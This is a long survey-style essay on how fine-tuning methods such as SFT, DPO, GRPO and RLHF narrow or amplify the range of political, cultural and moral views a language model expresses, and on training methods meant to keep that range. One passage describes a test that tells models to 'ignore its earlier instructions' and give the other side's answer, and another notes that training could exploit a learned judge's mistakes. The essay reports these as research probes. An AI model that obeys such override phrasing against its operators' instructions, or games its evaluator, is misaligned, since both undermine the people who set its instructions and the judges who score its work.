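The agreement score can mislead about uncertainty because it uses only the most probable answer. If a model learned a 60/40 mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a 60 per cent chance on every question, its most probable answer would always be the Democratic one. It would score 1.0 for agreement and 40 points for amplification, the highest possible for that mixture. A model that was certain of the Democratic answer on 60 of 100 questions and of the Republican answer on the other 40 would score 0.6 and show no amplification, although it expressed no uncertainty on any question.

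Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full answer distributions. Amplification remained but was smaller for every path, and it dropped most for SFT. This version measures how much closer a model's distribution is to one group's than to the other's, relative to the distance between the groups. It can also overstate amplification. If Democrats split 60/40 on a question and Republicans split 40/60, a model that splits 60/40 scores as fully agreeing with Democrats, even if it has only copied a 60/40 mixture.

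Answer confidence is a better guide than overall agreement to whether a spread of opinion survives fine-tuning. After SFT on evenly divided data, the models remained fairly undecided, as expected, because SFT matches the frequencies in its training text. A further round of DPO, with each side winning half the pairs, raised confidence from below 0.25 to about 0.7. Overall agreement stayed close to 0.5, so a developer who checked only for political balance would miss the change. These models therefore gave Democratic answers to about half the questions and Republican answers to the rest, and were nearly sure of each.

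This result is surprising because the DPO loss on evenly divided preferences is lowest when the odds don't move, so DPO should have left the undecided model undecided. Chance imbalances may explain the difference. Each question has 25 versions, an odd number, so if the researchers chose the winners at random, no question could be exactly balanced. Suppose the Democratic answer won 14 of the 25 pairs. At the researchers' penalty weight of 0.1, the log-odds shift that minimizes the loss is $\ln(14/11)/0.1$, or 2.4, which would move an even split to 92/8. DPO would then be amplifying chance imbalances in each question's labels, and the resulting shifts would cancel out across the whole set.

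GRPO's low amplification also needs careful interpretation. GRPO learns only from differences in reward among its eight samples, and a model that DPO has made confident usually gives the same answer eight times. Liu and colleagues suggest that this weakens the training signal. If so, the path ending in DPO then GRPO shows the least amplification partly because GRPO has few reward differences to learn from. That path also produces the most certain answers in the table. When GRPO came straight after SFT, the outcome depended on the model. On evenly divided data, confidence was 0.26 for Qwen3 and 0.37 for Llama 3.1, but close to 1 for OLMo 2.

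Reasoning also changed the results. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write a short first-person argument for each label, and trained the models to reason before choosing. Agreement then rose roughly in line with the share of each group's answers in the data, with little or no amplification. But confidence in the final answer was close to 1 at every mixture, including 50/50, because a paragraph that argues for one side nearly settles which option comes next. The model could still be uncertain about which argument to start writing. The researchers generated only one chain of reasoning per question, always taking the most probable next word, so their results don't show whether repeated sampling would restore the spread of answers.

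### Removing a lean once it is there

Liu and colleagues also tested whether later training on balanced data could undo an existing lean. They took eleven versions of Llama 3.1 whose Democratic agreement scores after SFT ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on all eleven mixtures.

After a new round of SFT, agreement crossed 0.5 when the new data were between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic, whatever the model's starting lean. DPO on evenly divided pairs left the models close to where they had started. The version trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO on data that were 60 per cent Democratic, became roughly neutral at 70 per cent, and leaned Democratic at 80 per cent. The version trained only on Democratic answers still leaned Democratic when 40 per cent of the pairs favoured Democrats, but leaned Republican when 30 per cent did.

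This agrees with the theory of reward training, in which evenly divided raters leave the model's starting odds unchanged. GRPO can fail to change a model's opinions at all. The wholly Republican model stayed Republican even when every reward went to Democratic answers. GRPO can't reward Democratic answers if the model never samples one.

The starting lean also affected how the models responded to prompts. In one test, the researchers told a model to ignore its earlier instructions and give the other group's answer. Models that were neutral after both SFT and the following stage switched on 58 per cent of the questions where they had sided with their slightly favoured group. Models that started with a Republican lean and ended neutral switched on only 7 per cent. The comparison covers only a few versions of one model, but it suggests that models with the same balanced score can differ considerably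 in how easily a user can change their answers.

### One-sided training on cultural values

Dierking and colleagues mainly study whether a user can still steer a model. They trained models on 2,953 everyday choices, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each choice has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. The dimensions come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede and include individualism versus collectivism, and acceptance of hierarchy versus equal standing.

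They rejected most datasets of moral judgements because those datasets treat one answer as the right one. That was sensible for studying disagreement, but it means the evidence concerns holidays and office hierarchies more than killing or lying. We don't yet know how easily the same training would shift a model's verdict on euthanasia.

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of twelve runs per method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept about half the questions out of training, including every question about work and family.

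They then measured each model's default answers, steerability and recognition. The default is the answer a model gives when the prompt mentions no perspective. To measure steerability, they told the model to follow a stated principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and checked whether it picked the matching answer. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction in both directions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. They measured recognition the same way, but asked the model which of the two answers fits the principle and told it that they weren't asking about its own preference.

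The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 on new questions. The last column shows the effect of a later repair. The free-text scores are another model's ratings on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced.

| Measure | Untrained | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
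| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text, default stance (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text, told to argue the opposite side (7 = complied) | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 |

The untrained default is 50 per cent because each dimension has a run in each direction. Steerability on multiple-choice questions fell from 88 to 27 per cent within 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through the data. The drop was just as large on subjects the researchers had excluded from training, which suggests that the models had learned something about the value and not only about particular questions.

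The loss was much milder in free text. Models that chose the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question could still write in favour of the other side when asked, though less forcefully. When they wrote essays without being told which side to take, their stance moved about 70 per cent of the way from balanced to the extreme, even though they had trained only on two-option questions. A user who asks for advice would therefore see the full narrowing, but could probably still get the opposing case by asking for it explicitly.

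### Weak penalties and divided raters

No commercial model is trained on a single unanimous value, so Dierking and colleagues' more realistic results come from varying the strength of the training and the agreement among raters. After RLHF with unanimous labels, Llama 3.1's default was on the trained side for 52 per cent of questions at $\beta = 5$, the setting with the strongest penalty for moving away from the starting model. The share was 69 per cent at $\beta = 20$ and above 90 per cent at nearly every setting from $\beta = 50$ upwards.

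To imitate disagreement, they reversed the preference label on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions. At the weakest penalty, $\beta = 1000$, a 75/25 split gave a default of 93 per cent on the trained side, within a point of the result with unanimous labels. The minority view had already largely disappeared in the reward models, which scored the majority's side higher on 92 to 100 per cent of the training questions, although a quarter of those questions carried the opposite label. The reward models had learned which value usually wins and favoured it on nearly every question.

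With 55/45 labels the default was 70 per cent. The model may be nearly sure of its answer to every question but favour the other side on some of them, so the 70 per cent probably doesn't reflect a mild lean. Liu and colleagues' confidence scores showed the same pattern after DPO. The typical reward gap was 0.01 or less, and at $\beta = 1000$ a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so even a tiny preference on a question would become near certainty. On the new questions, the 55/45 reward models scored the trained side higher about two thirds of the time, close to the 70 per cent that the trained models reached.

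Fine-tuning can fix a model's default answer without removing its ability to give another. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini moved the default almost completely to the trained side at every penalty strength, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent with the strongest penalty and fell below 25 per cent with the weakest.

The RLHF results on steerability are harder to trust. At $\beta = 10$ the trained models put only 13 per cent of their probability on the two answer letters combined, below the 50 per cent that *Principled Under Pressure* requires. In free text, models trained with a strong penalty were less steerable than those trained with a weak one, scoring 4.3 at $\beta = 10$ and 5.4 at $\beta = 1000$, the opposite of the multiple-choice pattern. Each configuration was also run only once, so there is no measure of how much the results vary by chance.

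### Cannot or will not

A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may be unable to identify the answer that side calls for, or it may identify that answer and still give its own. The recognition test separates these cases by asking the model to match answers to principles. If the model can do this but doesn't choose the matching answer when told to follow the principle, the problem is something like refusal. If it fails at both, it seems to have lost the ability to tell which answer fits which principle.

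Inability was much more common. Recognition and steerability fell together during training, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller group of questions, the model recognised the right answer but still didn't give it.

Dierking and colleagues then continued training the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone. Steerability recovered from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90 per cent of questions. The default weakened noticeably in two of the twelve runs, dropping to 35 per cent in one.

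The recognition test may not justify the word "cannot". A model that has learned to give the trained answer to any two-option question will fail the test even if it still understands both sides, and the free-text answers suggest that the models do. Their quick recovery also suggests this, since training on such a narrow task is unlikely to have taught them a whole value system from scratch. The researchers accept that part of the improvement may be transfer between the recognition and steering tasks, whose prompts are worded alike.

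A fall in steerability doesn't always come with a fall in recognition. In a replication on political survey questions, one-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Training on recognition then raised steerability to 66 per cent and recognition to 64 per cent. The untrained model had been poor at both tasks and already gave the liberal answer to 82 per cent of the questions, so it had less ability to lose.

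### How much comes from pretraining

These experiments show that fine-tuning can narrow the range of views a model expresses, but not that it explains the particular verdicts of a released model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning on 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate.

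Their method, cross-tuning, swaps the fine-tuning data between models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating every combination three times with different random seeds. Models that share data should have similar biases if the data cause them, while models that share a base should have similar biases if pretraining causes them. They compared the models' 32 bias scores and found that grouping by base model fitted better than grouping by data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets gave the same result.

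The results from Itzhak and colleagues are a reason not to attribute every bias to the fine-tuning data, but they don't rule out fine-tuning as a cause. Most of the scores they report for the two base models, T5 and OLMo, were close to zero before tuning. On one test of whether a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument, ordinary tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32, bringing out a large bias in both but in opposite directions. The experiment used supervised instruction data, not preference optimisation, and didn't measure moral verdicts or their spread.

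*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models built on different pretrained models. It finds that they differ in how they score agency (roughly, self-direction and achievement) against communion (concern for others), even when the preference data and training process are identical. The difference already appears in the pretrained models' probabilities. Two companies that start from different pretrained models could therefore use the same judgements from the same raters and still push their models towards different verdicts.

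Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the base model should matter most when later training includes little SFT on the topic. They repeated their experiments starting from instruction-tuned models, which had leans of their own. After SFT on the opinion data, these models' agreement scores differed by only 0.02 on average from those of models trained from a base, but the gap was larger after DPO or GRPO. SFT on a topic largely overwrites the starting lean, while the other methods build on it. Itzhak and colleagues' instruction data were general-purpose and probably included few examples that bore directly on the biases they measured, so it is unsurprising that the base model's pattern persisted.

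Developers can also introduce a lean through training data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of opposed Llama models answer 5,000 mathematics, commonsense or general-knowledge questions and trained smaller models on the answers. The teachers' agreement scores were on average 63 points apart. Their students ended up 1.5 to 5.6 points apart on the opinion questions, in the same direction as the teachers for all three student models. Most post-training data now come from other models, as they did for Olmo 3 Think. A chat model's verdict on a moral question that those data never touch probably still depends mostly on pretraining, but its verdicts on abortion or immigration, which come up often in real conversations, probably depend more on the people or models that wrote the examples.

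## Training methods designed to keep a spread of views

A training method that restores a model's range of verdicts can help explain why ordinary training removed it. If changing only the data brings the range back, the usual data were probably part of the cause, and the same reasoning applies to changing only the training objective. This inference is limited because a method can also give a model a range of verdicts that its base version never had. Most of these methods retrain a single model, but in *Modular Pluralism*, several models trained on different communities' texts pass their answers to a main model.

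### Learning from many people's answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps supervised fine-tuning but changes the training data. It introduces Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, taken from over 40 sources. The tasks involve people's survey answers, poems in a given form and numbers drawn at random.

Each training sequence contains a task description followed by a series of examples from the same source. For a survey respondent, the sequence might contain a description of the survey, a question about whether a white lie is ever acceptable, that person's answer, and then the next question. The training program shuffles the examples, omits the description a fifth of the time, and computes the usual cross-entropy loss on the answers alone. The model sees each sequence once.

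Each training sequence contains one person's survey answers, and the model sees each sequence only once. When it predicts the first answer, its only information is the survey's topic. Other sequences contain other people's answers to the same question, so it minimises its loss by matching how those people split. By the fourth answer, it has three earlier answers from the same person and can lower its loss further by adjusting to them. For example, someone who said it was wrong to keep a lost wallet will probably also condemn a lie. The single pass matters because a model that saw the sequences repeatedly could memorise each person's answers, and its probabilities would climb towards 1 again.

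Before testing the method, the researchers measured how ordinary instruction tuning affects this ability to adjust. They compared the base and released chat versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, giving each chat model the best of three prompt formats. Accuracy was significantly lower after tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons, higher in 7 and not significantly different in 33. (These counts add up to 75, so one of the figures is off.) Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot answer a person had preferred, which is close to what chat models are trained for. On eight general benchmarks, also with examples in the prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. Chat models can therefore still learn from examples when a question has one right answer, but they do worse when the examples should override an answer they already favour.

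Sorensen and colleagues tested versions of Gemma on the World Values Survey, which they had kept out of training. The chat version picked a respondent's actual answer almost as often as the base version (40.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1), but its probabilities were far too extreme. Its average loss was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base version, which means that it typically gave the person's answer a probability of under 2 per cent, while the base version gave it 22 per cent. After Spectrum Tuning of the base version, accuracy was 42.6 per cent and the loss was 1.36.

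On the multiple-choice tasks from unseen sources, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free-text tasks, they matched the base models in 28 comparisons, beat them in 4 and did worse in 1.

The researchers also asked questions with no examples in the prompt and compared each model's distribution with the real one on seven unseen datasets. The Spectrum-tuned models were closer than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equal in 10 and further away in 1. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the global opinion questions that Durmus and colleagues compiled in 2023. This is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance, so smaller values again mean a closer match.

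| Model | Base | Chat | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

The improvement over the base models is modest. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that guesses uniformly, so some of the base models' closeness could come from guessing. The gap between the chat models and the other two is much larger.

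In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,900 sequences in the same format but from tasks that test knowledge and skill. The average divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite and 0.083 for the untouched base models. The method and amount of data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the kind of data. But 0.111 is far below the chat models' average of 0.228, so a small amount of this single-answer data explains only part of the effect of commercial post-training.

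The other experiment started from the chat models instead of the base models. After one pass through the data, the average divergence on datasets the models had not trained on fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same value as when starting from the base models. This suggests that chat training had mostly hidden the models' knowledge of how people's answers vary, although some of that knowledge may have come from Spectrum Suite.

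Spectrum-tuned models score about as well as base models on general benchmarks but worse than chat models, and they often ignore instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that good chat performance may conflict with these properties so strongly that developers will need separate models for each.

### Writing the mixture into the objective

Dierking and colleagues wanted to keep reward training and control only how often each view appears. In their approach, the developer specifies a target distribution $q$ over perspectives for each prompt that calls for several. (Preference matching would take the mixture from the raters instead.) Training then maximises the usual objective $J$, which is reward minus the KL penalty, subject to a limit on how far the model may stray from the target:

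$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of the model's answers that express perspective $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Let $\pi_R$ be the model that ordinary reward training would produce, with shares $p_R(s)$. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best model under the constraint gives an answer $y$ with perspective $s$ the probability

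$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_R(y)\,\frac{p^*(s)}{p_R(s)}$$

Here $p^*(s)$ is the perspective's new share, and the fraction is the same for every answer that takes the same side. If reward training has taught the model to write clear, polite defences of a white lie, the constrained model writes the same defences in the same proportions and changes only how often it defends the lie. The new shares are a compromise between $p_R$ and the target. For two perspectives A and B, the odds are

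$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \left(\frac{q(A)}{q(B)}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{p_R(A)}{p_R(B)}\right)^{1-w}$$

The weight $w$ is $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$. The developer chooses $\eta$, and a smaller $\eta$ means a closer match to the target.

If a model starts at 50/50 and raters split 55/45, ordinary reward training at $\beta = 20$ gives the majority verdict a probability of 98 per cent. With a 55/45 target and $\eta = 1$, that probability is 59 per cent, and raising $\beta$ to 100 increases it only to 60. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the odds approach the target odds multiplied by $e^{\eta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. A small gap therefore no longer produces a near-unanimous verdict, but a large one still does. A gap of 4, which means that about 98 per cent of raters agree, would give the majority verdict more than 98 per cent even with the target in place.

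Estimating $p(s)$ for each prompt would take many samples, so the practical version, called stance-distribution matching, pools the prompts. One language model identifies prompts that touch on the chosen value, and another rates each answer's stance from 1 to 7. The training program keeps a running tally of recent ratings and adds $\ln(q/p)$ to each answer's reward. If the target share for a stance is 25 per cent and only 5 per cent of recent answers took it, the next answer that takes it has 1.6 added to its reward. If a stance appears twice as often as the target, the next answer that takes it has 0.7 subtracted.

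Pooling makes the guarantee much weaker, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. A model can meet a pooled target while answering every question one-sidedly, as long as it favors different sides on different questions. Someone who asks it a single question then gets no spread of views. Similarly, after DPO on evenly divided data, Liu and colleagues' models leaned to neither party overall but were nearly sure of each answer.

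The test consisted of two preliminary runs on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Each run rewarded one end of one cultural dimension and set a target distribution on another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 on attitudes to hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 on individualism. On the rewarded dimensions, which had no target, the default moved toward the rewarded end as usual, from 43 to 97 per cent in one run and from 82 to 91 per cent in the other.

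Both targets gave the middle of the scale no probability, so the training discouraged balanced answers. In the individualism run, the share of neutral answers fell from 24 to 14 per cent, which accounted for most of the improvement. A developer who thinks a balanced summary is the best reply to a contested question would want a different target. The method works with either kind of target but can't determine which is better.

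### Training on survey percentages

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used the percentage of people who chose each answer as the training target. On a question about education spending, for example, the target for "a top priority" is 54 per cent, because 54 per cent of Americans chose it. This keeps the disagreement that Liu and colleagues' labels left out.

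Jo fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.2 on 70 per cent of 1,506 Pew questions. On the remaining questions, the average distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale. Raising the sampling temperature instead, with one setting for all questions, reduced the distance to 0.17. Making the model less sure, without teaching it anything about opinions, was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the improvement. Some of that may again be the uniform guesser's advantage, since a very high temperature makes every answer equally likely.

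In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on one of eight topics, such as religion, gender or COVID-19, and tested it on the others. The match with the public improved for all but one pair of training and test topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology helped most with questions about online culture. Flattening the model's probabilities would help on every topic, so it probably explains part of the improvement. The larger gains between related topics suggest that the model also learned something about which opinions go together.

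The benefit did not extend to free text. Jo sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, including the model's views on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference after training. Dierking and colleagues had found that one-sided multiple-choice training carried over strongly to essays. The results may differ because Jo used a much smaller model or compared the answers informally. Learning to divide probability among letters also may not teach a model to argue for a side when it writes. Jo's training also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test and made the model less certain of answers that have nothing to do with opinion.

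### Preferring the rarer of two good answers

Preference optimisation can also widen the range of a model's answers if the preference pairs reward variety. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) showed this in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* with ReDiPO, a recipe that uses ordinary DPO and changes only how the pairs are built.

For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers from the base model and 16 from its chat version. The chat version rewrote the base model's answers in its own style, with instructions to keep their content and stance. The researchers then removed unsafe answers and any that a reward model scored well below the chat version's average. They paired answers that had similar reward scores and, in each pair, labelled as preferred the one less like its nearest neighbour among all the answers. Because the two answers were of similar quality, the label mostly reflected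 which one was more unusual.

The table shows how many of ten answers to the same prompt were meaningfully different, averaged over 100 prompts that allow many answers.

| Model | Base | Chat | Chat + ordinary DPO | Chat + ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

When asked ten times to name a combat sport, Llama gave the same sentence about boxing every time after ordinary DPO, whereas after ReDiPO it also named wrestling, judo and karate. When the researchers chose pairs at random from the same filtered answers, OLMo 3's score barely changed (5.8). The gain therefore came from the labels, which supports the view that DPO narrows or widens a model's range of answers depending on the contrast between the answers in each pair. ReDiPO also made the models slightly less likely to comply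 with harmful requests, but it lowered Llama's score on a test of following precise instructions from 74 to 68 per cent.

Samuel and colleagues trained on brainstorming, creative writing and general questions, and did not test moral dilemmas, where their method would raise problems. It measures variety by comparing embeddings, which reflect an answer's wording and form as well as its verdict. It also sets no target for how common each view should be, so it could make a view far more common in the model's answers than it is among people. The rewriting in the chat version might also soften a blunt verdict. When one of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model, the original topic survived at least partly in 93 per cent of those for OLMo 3 but only 70 per cent of those for Qwen3.

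### When reward maximisation does as well

All of these methods are based on the assumption that a spread of views is worth recovering. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* They expected moral reasoning to benefit from distribution matching, which samples answers in proportion to their reward, because dilemmas have several defensible answers. They compared it with methods that simply maximise reward and found little support for the assumption.

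The reward came from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 scoring criteria. A typical criterion is whether an answer identifies a particular consideration, and each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge during training, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate its scoring. The small model agreed with GPT-5 on 87 per cent of judgements for ordinary dilemmas and 69 per cent for a second set that requires reasoning within a named ethical theory.

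The table gives the average score of eight answers per question. FlowRL is the distribution-matching method, and the four methods above it maximise reward.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, dilemmas | Llama 3.1 8B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5 7B, named theory | Llama 3.1 8B, named theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
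| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column but lost to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, in all of them. A developer who wants the highest-scoring moral reasoning therefore has no reason, on these results, to choose distribution matching. But the results don't show that reward maximisation is better in general, since PPO and GRPO also maximise reward.

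Zhang and colleagues also looked at why variety didn't help. For six questions from each subject, they mapped 500 high-scoring answers by meaning. Answers to mathematics problems fell into several clusters, while those to moral dilemmas formed a single cluster. As with Olmo 3, answers with similar embeddings may still reach different verdicts, but in one worked example the verdicts converged too. In that example, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Two answers from each of three methods, including FlowRL, listed the pros and cons of praise and honesty, then recommended a truthful, constructive review and a private word with the brand.

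This seriously challenges the idea that changing the objective is enough. FlowRL aims for probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, so its spread of answers follows the reward, not the opinions of any population. If one kind of answer earns the highest reward, FlowRL will also concentrate on it. The blogger's case also suggests that some narrowing is an improvement. A constructive, honest review may be better than either option in the question, and a base model that split evenly between praise and criticism would not have produced one.

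But the scores measure the quality of each answer separately, and averaging eight scores gives no credit for differences between the answers. The experiment therefore tests whether seeking variety raises quality, but not whether it preserves a range of verdicts. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, a conference abstract of the work, is more cautious than the original paper. It states that the findings "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment" and ties them to the evaluator's reward. It also describes training and evaluation as sharing a pipeline built on the small judge, so a method that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score well in both.

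### What the rubric rewards

*MoReBench* has some protection against favouring one verdict. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. With 30 cases, though, the test can't rule out a small bias, and reward training amplifies small differences. Under its formula, a real gap of 0.02 would turn a 50/50 split into 88/12 at $\beta = 100$.

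A rubric can also be neutral between two verdicts and still favour a compromise. The test compared arguments for one action with arguments for the other, but not with a compromise between them. Nearly 39 per cent of the criteria concern whether an answer identifies relevant considerations, and another 24 per cent concern whether it explains how they interact. An answer that discusses both sides and then proposes a way to satisfy them should meet many of these criteria, while "No, lying is always wrong" would meet very few, even if sincerely held. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria. *MoReBench* has a second version of its score that corrects for length, but the formula that Zhang and colleagues used as a reward does not.

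The rubric, however, favours thorough answers that end in a practical recommendation over vague ones. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied only 32 per cent of the criteria for a helpful outcome, which the benchmark's designers attribute to its habit of giving detached analysis and a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. This is a reasonable idea of good advice, but it describes one style of moral reasoning, and training on the rubric will make a model's answers more alike in form even if the model can still reach any verdict.

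In the set of questions that name a theory, the experts wrote criteria only from within that theory. A question about what a Kantian should do has a narrower range of good answers than the dilemma itself, so a method that encourages varied answers is less useful there. Switching between Kantian and utilitarian reasoning on request is steerability, which does not require a spread of views in the default answer.

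### Should an adviser answer by lottery?

The best argument for matching a population's distribution of views applies to tasks where the user wants that distribution. Jo gives the example of a voter asking how Californians are likely to vote on a ballot measure. Social scientists who simulate survey respondents also need the dissenters as well as the majority. Sorensen and colleagues add a safety argument for AI agents that act on a person's behalf. An agent with accurate probabilities for what the person wants can act when it is confident and ask when it isn't, while an overconfident agent will rarely ask.

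A model that matches a population's spread of views can give inconsistent advice. If the population splits 55/45 on whether to help a terminally ill mother die, two people in identical circumstances could ask the model the same question and receive opposite advice. Dierking and colleagues make a related point in defence of pooling. They argue that a target for each prompt requires the model to change its stance when someone repeats the same request, whereas the mix that matters in use is the one across all prompts that involve a value.

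Choosing a verdict at random is also a poor way to act on uncertainty. If a model's evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that an act is wrong, the model will be right 70 per cent of the time if it always gives that verdict, but 58 per cent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$) if it draws the verdict at random with the same odds. This calculation assumes that there is a correct answer. Some philosophers deny that, but they still need a reason to prefer a random verdict to a considered one.

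The main argument for varied answers is that they would avoid pushing millions of users the same way, as a single verdict does. The same argument favours balanced summaries. Balance across questions doesn't remove the problem, because a model that is permissive about white lies and strict about euthanasia can be balanced overall while pushing everyone the same way on each question.

A model could instead express the uncertainty within each answer. If it says that it leans towards refusing, that the considerations are closely balanced, and that about 45 per cent of people disagree, everyone receives the same advice and can see that the question is unsettled. The model would need to estimate the distribution of views accurately but not sample its verdict from it. The SimBench results suggest that chat models can often estimate such percentages even when their own answers are one-sided. For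 this purpose, the accurate probabilities that Spectrum Tuning restores may be more useful than the varied answers that come with them.

### Which population counts

Someone has to choose whose opinions a target distribution represents. If 60 per cent of people in one country accept a white lie and 30 per cent in another, a model that gives the two countries equal weight will accept it 45 per cent of the time and match neither. Weighting by population would favour the larger country, and weighting by users would favour the country with more users. Jo's model learned from Americans, so a closer match to its training data could be a worse match for anyone else. Dierking and colleagues treat the choice of principles as a normative problem, separate from the technical one they address, and leave how to choose targets to future work. The targets in their test are symmetrical distributions that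 don't describe any actual population.

Training on a rubric also involves choosing whose views to represent, though the choice is less visible. Of the experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench*, 55 per cent were from the United States and 17 per cent from the United Kingdom, and 74 per cent were men. A second expert reviewed each rubric, which reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of views the group shares. Ordinary preference data come from whichever raters the developer hired, or from another model.

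Steerability makes the choice of population less important, because a steerable model needs the population's distribution only until it learns something about the person asking. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but adapts the recipes for a vegan. This works well for recipes, where the user's preference settles the question, but less well for moral advice, where a model that infers someone's views and repeats them is only agreeing with that person. For example, a man deciding whether to report his brother to the police may most need to hear an argument he hasn't considered.
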